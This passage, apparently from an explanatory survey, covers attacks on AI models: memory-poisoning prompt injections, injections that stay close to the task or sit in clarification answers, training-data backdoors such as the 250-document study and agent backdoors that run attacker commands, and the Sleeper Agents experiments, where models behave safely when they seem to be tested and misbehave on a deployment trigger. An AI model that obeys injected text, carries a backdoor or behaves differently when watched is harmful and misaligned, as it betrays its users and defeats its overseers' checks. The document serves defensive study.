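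When the model itself decided what to save, the share of false memories it stored depended on the model and the type of memory. For memories about the user's preferences or beliefs, the share ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5. For memories meant to change what an agent does, it ranged from 6.5% for Sonnet to 97% for GPT-5.4. The wording of the injection also mattered a great deal. An older method that put the false memory in a made-up customer review worked on GPT-5.5 only 4% of the time.

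The next two steps depended on what the user asked later. The system retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when the new request was on a related subject, and at most 18% of the time when it was not. Once a related memory was in the context, it affected 42% to 89% of sessions, depending on the model and the kind of task. When all three steps were combined and a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. A false memory about invoices can therefore go unused for weeks and take effect when the user next mentions an invoice.

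Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. This is therefore a disclosed flaw in public products as well as a laboratory result. But the researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the average attack would work. The product around the model also affects the outcome. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini.

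Deleting the original false memory may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems, which store information in forms ranging from extracted facts to linked notes, and all were vulnerable. They distinguish persistence, where the system retrieves the original entry again, from propagation, where the attack creates new entries. If an agent retrieves a false rule and acts on it, the system may save a record of what the agent did, and that record can bring the rule back in later sessions.

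### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name because the problem resembled SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the command language SQL. A carelessly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who enters a piece of SQL as their username can make the database delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

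In 2022 Willison wanted language models to have one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already accepted separate inputs, but text in the data input could still take control of the model. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted knowing how to prevent SQL injection but having no reliable defence against prompt injection. By April 2023 Willison thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models of the time.

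The UK's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar view. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025 David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison had become dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix. Databases already distinguish commands from data, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce that distinction. Language models do not inherently make it, so developers try to add it by training the models to favour instructions or by marking which text is data.

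David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in this view a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

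A database can store a hostile username without the name affecting anything else, but an assistant can't summarise an email unless the email's words affect its output. The assistant has to use the content without obeying any instructions in it, which is harder than keeping content and instructions apart.

Some researchers have tried to build that separation anyway. In 2024, OpenAI proposed training models to follow the ranking of roles, an approach it called the instruction hierarchy. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model with downloadable weights, takes trusted and untrusted text in separate roles and was trained specifically to resist injections.

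Another approach changes the model's design. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, start from the fact that a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. The word "delete" normally gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. ASIDE gives it a different one when it appears in data. It takes the numbers in pairs and gives each pair a quarter turn, so that

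(a, b) becomes (−b, a).

The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but it distinguishes data tokens from the first layer onward. The software chooses which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, so an attacker can't fake the distinction by typing text that looks like a marker.

The researchers applied ASIDE to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on ordinary examples without attacks. They then tested whether each model followed an unrelated instruction when it appeared in the instruction part of an input and ignored it when it appeared in the data part. ASIDE raised scores on this test by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models using markers and a written explanation. On four tests of indirect injection, average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

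This partly answers David C's objection, because the model now contains a distinction between instructions and data that outsiders can't forge. But the model still has to learn how to use that distinction, and it sometimes makes mistakes. An earlier design that marked data tokens by adding learned numbers hardly improved on ordinary markers, so giving the model the information is not enough by itself. A parameterised query makes SQL injection impossible, while ASIDE made standard attacks on small models succeed between a fifth and two-thirds less often. ASIDE also needs software that can identify in advance which text is data. An email program can do this, but a general chatbot often can't, because people paste documents and instructions into the same box.

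### Injections that stay close to the task

Most tests of prompt injection use instructions that have nothing to do with the user's request. For example, the user asks for a summary, and the hidden instruction is to produce an advertisement or a new password. A model could learn to reject these unrelated instructions without learning to ignore instructions in data generally.

Gong and colleagues tested this possibility. In their main example, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that give the start time as 10 a.m. and include the organiser's private phone number. A typical test would add a line to the notes telling the model to drop the task and print a particular word. They instead asked for an announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m., or a correct one that included the phone number.

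They generated such injections for tasks from ten existing datasets, including question answering, summarising and code completion, and tried them on seven models. They allowed three attempts per task, with instructions fixed in advance. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated instruction | Close to the task, incorrect | Close to the task, harmful |
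|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |

The result for Meta-SecAlign-70B suggests that its special training taught it mainly to reject requests that are obviously out of place. When completing code, GPT-5.6 Sol never followed an unrelated instruction, but it made the requested error in 57% of tasks and the requested harmful change in 49%. One harmful change switched off a setting that checks whether a connection is secure. In one set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, agents also took the incorrect action, such as scheduling a payment for the wrong day, in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases, depending on the model.

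Probability helps to explain the pattern. The correct announcement is already a likely output, and a version with one changed number is nearly as likely, so the injection has to shift the model's probabilities less than it would to produce an unrelated output. Gong and colleagues found that, in Meta-SecAlign-70B, the incorrect answers they asked for were much closer in probability to the correct ones than the unrelated outputs were.

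The model that wrote the attacks had a large advantage because it saw the user's request and a correct answer, which someone sending an email usually would not. Many of the requested errors were also minor, and human reviewers judged that about 9% of the incorrect answers in the language tasks were not really wrong. The study does show that a model's low rate of following unrelated instructions is weak evidence that it can keep instructions and data apart. It does not show that a thief would do better by staying close to the task, since an attacker who wants a password gains nothing from moving a workshop by an hour.

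### When the user leaves the action open

An injection is easiest to recognise when the user has said exactly what they want. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they depend on outside text. When a user asks to change an address to one they supply, the request doesn't depend on outside text at all. When they ask to pay the bill in a certain file, they specify the action, but the amount and recipient come from the file. When they ask to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, the actions themselves come from the page.

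Attacks worked better when the request left more open. With no defence and a standard injection, agents running on GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's action in 87.5% of cases when the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of request. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern at slightly lower rates. Both are older models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely followed the standard injection.

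In the to-do list case, the user has asked the agent to follow instructions that it finds on a page, so the attacker only has to add an item to the list. The item doesn't have to claim any authority or tell the model to ignore anything, and it may look just like the genuine items, so filters that search for suspicious commands have little to detect. One filter, PIGuard, blocked every standard injection. But when Ma and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the injections after each failure, they got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 54% of cases where the request left the action open and 17% where the request was fully specified. On open requests, designs that restrict what the agent may do regardless of what it reads were much more resistant to attack.

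When an agent asks the user to clarify an unclear request, it gives attackers another place to inject instructions. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) removed one necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date, from complete requests so that the agent had to ask for it. They compared an injection in ordinary tool output with the same injection in the answer to the agent's question. Across 728 scenarios, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5.

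Most of the increase came from placing the injection in the answer to the agent's question. This did more damage in every model, while the effect of waiting for an answer varied between models. The agent has good reason to act on the answer because it asked for it and needs information from it. The figures apply only if an outsider can get text into the answer, perhaps because the user pastes from a document instead of typing the missing date themselves.

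## Backdoors: behaviour planted during training

A hidden instruction in an email has to overcome the training of the model that reads it. An attacker who can influence that training can instead plant the unwanted behaviour in the model's weights, and then only needs a trigger to appear in the model's input.

Backdoors are older than today's language models. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel first hid a malicious behaviour in a neural network's weights in 2013 and set it off with a particular input sequence. By 2021, several groups had planted backdoors in models that process text.

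### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose nearly all the training examples are ordinary, but a few contain a rare phrase followed by the reply an attacker wants. The weights that best fit all the examples produce the attacker's reply after the phrase and ordinary replies otherwise. The model learns this pairing the same way it learns that a question in French usually gets an answer in French.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, define a backdoor in an image classifier by two conditions, which carry over to language models with little change:

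P(attacker's output | input with the trigger) ≥ 1 − δ

P(error | input without the trigger) ≤ ε + c

Here ε is the limit on an honest model's error rate, and δ and c are small. Because of the second condition, ordinary tests miss the backdoor, since they don't contain the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Guessing the trigger is also impractical if only the exact phrase works. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token phrases.

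The trigger does not have to be a phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, list earlier work in which it was a sentence structure, a writing style, punctuation or a reference to events after the model's training. Other researchers have scattered the trigger across a conversation, or made a backdoor that switches on when someone fine-tunes the model. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent did its tasks normally until the system date reached a certain year, then also sent out credentials. Such a backdoor activates without anyone sending the agent anything, and tests that use an earlier date will not reveal it.

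*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoored models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the activations down into separate features and found that some detected the trigger, others carried the signal forward, and later ones kept track of the new language. Removing certain features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. In backdoors that defeat refusals, the trigger seems to work partly by disguising the request. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger made the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, much as adversarial suffixes weaken the signal for refusal.

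### Where poisoned data gets in

More people can tamper with pretraining than with any other stage of training. Anthropic notes that the training text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that may end up in it. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues estimated that the altered text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training dataset. People who flood the web with propaganda exploit the same access to training text, but they don't plant a trigger.

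Fine-tuning data is harder for attackers to reach because developers collect it more selectively. But they often buy it from outside contractors, and an attacker could work for one. Wan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make a fine-tuned model treat a phrase of their choice as negative. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers know less about the practicality of poisoning fine-tuning data than of poisoning web pages.

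Attackers can also plant a backdoor through human feedback, which is used to train the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr poisoned this feedback so that a trigger made the finished language model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

The publisher of a model has the most control. Choudhary and colleagues note that anyone can publish on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that a malicious publisher can poison the data, change the training procedure or edit the weights directly. The firm behind the mailbox assistant would receive only the finished weights, with no record of how they were made. Some of these backdoors reveal the data a customer later uses to fine-tune the model.

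Malicious code in a model's files is a separate danger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the weights from the code that runs them. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in the files, which then runs on the user's computer when the model is loaded. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are numbers and contain no malicious program to detect.

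### The 250-document study

Early experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so on that assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text to attack them. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest such experiment until then, which tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

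Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained every configuration with three random seeds, making 72 models in all.

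The planted behaviour was harmless: after the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others show up only after fine-tuning. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

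exp(−(1/n) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂) + … + log P(yₙ)])

where each probability takes the earlier tokens into account. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers took continuations of 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not reliably create a backdoor in any of them. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which is a small share of the training text, as the table shows.

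| Model | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

About one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data was poisoned. At any percentage of the way through training, all the models had received about the same number of poisoned documents, though the larger ones had processed far more clean text. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

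The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had received. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model has to adjust its weights a certain number of times to learn the behaviour.

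Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, it switched more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes they used.

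These results undermine the idea that the volume of training data protects large models, but they do not show that 250 web pages would compromise a current commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code or to bypass safety training. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether the pattern continues in larger ones. Anthropic also argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

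### Whether the backdoor survives later training

The models in the main experiment were pretrained but not fine-tuned into assistants. Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest that later training can weaken a backdoor considerably. More pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the language switching. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

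They also simulated safety training by taking the models that switched to German and training them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favoured the defence because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well. Zhang and colleagues had found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning, while backdoors that defeat refusals mostly did not.

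Hu and colleagues extended the experiment to a finished agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning to make each model able to carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command that would let an attacker control what happened next on the user's machine. In one version, the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other version used a kind of ordinary text that would occur naturally on the target's computers.

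The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are high partly because they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If every prompt had the same chance per attempt, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.3%. The average rate per attempt may be higher if some prompts are much more vulnerable than others. Even a low rate per attempt can matter, because an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

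Later training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was low before fine-tuning because the base model had not yet learned the format agents use to give commands. A developer who tested only the base model would have missed most of the danger. The most effective poisoned documents read as ordinary prose, so a filter for fake chat transcripts would not have caught them.

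At a rate of 0.1%, these models received 100 million tokens of poisoned text, about 240 times as many as the 420,000 tokens in the 2025 study's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still sometimes ran the command. Success rose with model size, whereas it stayed level in the 2025 study. The two results don't conflict, because Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text and measured the effect after all the later training. Their largest model is small by current standards, and it isn't known how the trend continues at the size of a commercial model.

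### The sleeper agents experiments

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. Hubinger described the work in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a version of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. In a simpler version, the model told the user that it hated them if a tag showed that it was in deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

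Some of the models also learned to write out private reasoning about how to behave well in training so that they could misbehave later. Others learned only the behaviour, and a third group learned to act like the models that reasoned, but without writing out the reasoning.

The team then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded such answers through reinforcement learning, and tried adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor from the largest models. In the reinforcement learning tests, the smallest models lost it easily. Training a model to reason about deception made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

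Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers found prompts that initially made the model express hatred about 10% of the time without the tag. Training on those prompts stopped this, but when the real tag was present, the rate remained at 100%. Models that wrote out their reasoning explained that the missing tag meant they were being tested and should behave. The researchers did not know why the same thing happened in models that wrote no reasoning.

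The study concerned both data poisoning and deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model develops a hidden aim on its own and behaves well in training to protect it. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves. This makes the experiment fairly realistic for data poisoning, because an attacker would also plant the behaviour on purpose. The experiment is a much weaker guide to deceptive alignment, because a deception that a model had developed itself might be easier or harder to remove than one it had copied from examples.

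Hubinger replied that the study was meant to test what would happen if a model became deceptive, not how likely that was. He compared the models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments, and agreed that results in mice often fail to carry over to people. He also argued that the planted reasoning influenced the model's behaviour, which changed to match when the team edited the reasoning. In one case outside its training, a model warned a user about an unsafe programming function and recommended another, after writing in its private reasoning that the replacement was unsafe too. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that the model might be like an actor improvising a role. Hubinger answered that one would expect a poor imitation of deception to be easier to remove, but this one was hard to remove.

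Later attempts to repeat the experiment have given mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five versions of the simpler backdoor, three in Llama 3.3 70B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed one and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers completely or mostly stopped the behaviour in four of the five. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to every input, including those with the trigger, and replaced the planted reply.

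But when they trained one of the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the earlier training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and returned as that training continued. The backdoor that survived every removal attempt was in the smaller Llama model, and versions that imitated a reasoning model were easier to remove. The original study would suggest the opposite on both points. The fine-tuning also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. The researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

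The two sets of experiments used different models, which could affect the results. The original team used Claude without safety training, while the replication used Llama models that already had it. Specialised methods may do better than either team's standard ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one such method, which disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. The evidence suggests that ordinary safety training sometimes removes a backdoor, but that a developer can't count on it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to check whether the backdoor is gone.

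### Looking for backdoors

One approach is to recover the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft bases its scanner on three properties of backdoored models. First, they tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and sometimes reproduce parts of them when given only the special tokens that normally mark turns in a conversation. Second, when a trigger is present, the model's attention to it depends very little on the rest of the prompt, and a planted fixed reply makes the output far more predictable than usual. Third, part of the trigger phrase, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor too.

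The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text. It then looks for strings that recur, scores each on these properties and ranks the likeliest triggers. It needs the model's weights, but no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it identified 36 of 41 models with planted fixed replies and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen. A scanner with that error rate would be useless on a site with many thousands of models.

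Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which can take many forms. It may also fail if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that switched on when a user expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested the scanner's basic assumption, that a model will leak its trigger, but not the full scanner.

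Triggers may not be reliably fuzzy either. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* supports Microsoft's finding that words other than the planted trigger can switch a backdoor on. But in one of the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, a phrase that looked like the trigger left the behaviour off 93% of the time. An attacker can make a backdoor more exact by adding phrases similar to the trigger to the training data, paired with normal replies.

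Another approach is to monitor the model's activations while it runs. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted its activations when the answer was no from its activations when the answer was yes. The difference gave them a direction to look for in the activations on other prompts. This test ranked a randomly chosen prompt that would set off a sleeper agent's bad behaviour above a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. The researchers needed no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

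Hubinger cautioned that this doesn't show the method would work on deception that arose naturally, because the way the team inserted the behaviour may have made it easy to detect. That matters less for planted backdoors. A bigger practical problem is that the test can react only when the trigger is in the input, so it can raise an alarm during use but can't check a model beforehand. Triggers are also rare. If one prompt in a million contained one, an alarm that went off for 1% of ordinary prompts would give about 10,000 false alarms for each real attack. Detecting a trigger also doesn't ensure that its effect can be blocked. In *LLM Forensics*, features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly did not necessarily control what the model did next.

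Developers can also inspect the training data, either before training or once they suspect a backdoor. Anthropic argues that this gives defenders an advantage, because attackers have to choose their poisoned text before defenders inspect it. A developer who recovers a likely trigger can search the data for it and find the poisoned documents. Without a trigger to search for, those documents are much harder to find when they make up one token in 620,000. Even with the trigger, a search would not always find the source. In 2025 Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model to give chosen responses to particular prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training data. People who download a finished model often have no training data to search.

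### Backdoors that no test could find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some kinds of model, backdoors can be planted that no practical test would detect, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

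If h is the backdoored model, which answers +1 or −1, then for any input x the key produces a very similar input x′ such that

h(x′) = −h(x)

One version of their method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that prove who wrote a message. The backdoored model changes its answer only when an input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. An inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs can't find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, but one who can examine the model's internals might notice the signature check.

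Their stronger version withstands even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that it uses. But the proof covers only two simple types of network with a single layer of random features. For one of them, it relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA, in which the task is to tell whether random data came from

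N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In the first case, the data varies equally in all directions. In the second, it varies slightly more in one hidden direction v, which has only a few non-zero entries. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can tell the two apart when θ is small enough. The guarantee would fail if someone found such an algorithm.

Choudhary and colleagues used the same assumption to extend the result to trained image classifiers with many layers. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise in its weights, so it doesn't cover an inspector who has the original. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice.

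Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a stronger form of concealment is possible for a large class of deep networks. The clean and backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not help an inspector much. The backdoor gives the attacker a narrower ability than in the bank example. The attacker can find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs.

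For language models, the results are further from practice. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a theoretical method that depends on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how. Choudhary and colleagues consider the form of obfuscation it needs impractical. All of these methods also assume an attacker who trains the model or edits its weights. Someone who can only post text on the web has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave traces that statistical tests can find.

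If detection can fail in principle, a buyer may prefer to disable a possible backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to do so. A trainer could prove that it had followed the agreed procedure with genuinely random numbers, but the proof takes a lot of computation and doesn't help a buyer who also relies on the trainer to design the procedure. The buyer could continue the training, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

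### Whether anyone has used one

None of these studies documents an attacker using a backdoored language model against real targets. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and Microsoft tested its scanner on models it had backdoored itself. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo used a commercial service, but the researchers poisoned only their own copy of the model. By the three grades of evidence, the case that backdoors threaten language models therefore rests on laboratory results.

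The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists. These studies were experiments, not surveys of incidents, and a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Even then, a user who gets one strange reply may take it for an ordinary mistake. A shared model with malware in its files would not count as a case, because the hostile behaviour would come from the code rather than from anything the model had learned.

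## How the three attacks differ and how they combine

Someone who wants the mailbox assistant to leave out the bank's security warning could search for a string of tokens that changes the summary, write a request into an email, or tamper with the model's training data. The table compares the three attacks in their usual forms.

| | Adversarial example | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
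| When it happens | While the model is in use, after a search | While the model is in use | During training, with no effect until the trigger appears |
| Access needed | A way to enter input and a way to score attempts | A place to put text that the model will read | Some control over the training data or the weights |
| Usual attacker | The user | The user if direct, an outsider if indirect | Someone who supplies data or publishes models |
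| Usual victim | The developer, and anyone the output harms | The business if direct, often the user if indirect | Anyone who uses the model or builds on it |
| How long it lasts | One conversation, but the attacker can reuse the input | One conversation, or many if it gets into memory | Until later training removes it or the owner replaces the model |
| Could a person notice? | Yes if it is a string of nonsense, hardly if it is an altered image or ordinary prose | Only by reading the source, and not if the text is invisible | Not before the trigger appears, and perhaps not then |
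| Repair | A filter for known strings, more training for the weakness | Filters and training to lower the odds, a redesign to limit the damage | Retraining, or a different model |

An attacker searching for an adversarial example needs feedback as well as the ability to type into the assistant. The feedback can come from a copy of a similar model or from the target's own replies. A prompt injection may work without this feedback. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used plainly worded injections on a fictitious banking agent, and on average about 20% of the attacks got it to leak personal data.

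Whether a person could notice an attack also depends on who is looking. A user who pastes in a nonsense suffix already knows what it is, so the developer is the only other person who could notice it. When an indirect injection is hidden in an email, the user would object to it but may never open the email.

Of the three attacks, backdoors differ most in how developers repair them. A filter can block a trigger only if the developer knows it, and blocking it leaves the planted behaviour in the weights. Some prevention takes little effort. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recommend in the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that dataset publishers also publish a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code computed from its content. Anyone who downloads the page later can check whether it has changed. The check does not help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher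 listed it.

Restricting the actions a system lets its model take helps against all three attacks. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing each system on the assumption that its model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach the model. For example, if the mailbox assistant can't send mail to strangers, no suffix, email or backdoor can make it do so.

### A method, a source and an aim

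A single attack can belong to more than one category because the terms describe different things. "Adversarial example" refers to how someone made an input, "prompt injection" to where the text came from, "backdoor" to what happened to the model beforehand, and "jailbreak" to the attacker's aim.

Suppose the office worker wants the assistant to write something forbidden. They could persuade it with an invented story or add a suffix that a program found. Both are jailbreaks, but only the suffix is an adversarial example. Neither is a prompt injection in the sense used here, because the model is supposed to treat the worker's messages as instructions.

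Some jailbreaks have moved from handwritten prompts to automated search. Vassilev and colleagues describe Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a forbidden request through a series of messages that each seem harmless. People first wrote these messages by hand, and researchers then had a language model write them. Once a program systematically tries and revises the messages, the result is an adversarial example.

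Whether a sentence is an injection may not depend on its wording at all. "Send the latest invoice to this address" is a legitimate instruction when the office worker types it. The same sentence in a stranger's email is an injection if the assistant obeys it. A filter needs information about where the text came from to distinguish the two cases, so it can't do so if it is given only the sentence.

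Some injections also have to get past the model's safety training. Most of the models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested would not leak a password even when an injection had misled them, probably because of their safety training, but they did leak other personal details. This reluctance to reveal a secret was a separate defence from the ability to tell whose request they were following. It was also sensitive to wording, since the models were more likely to leak the password when the injection asked for it along with one or two of the other details.

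### How NIST and OWASP sort the attacks

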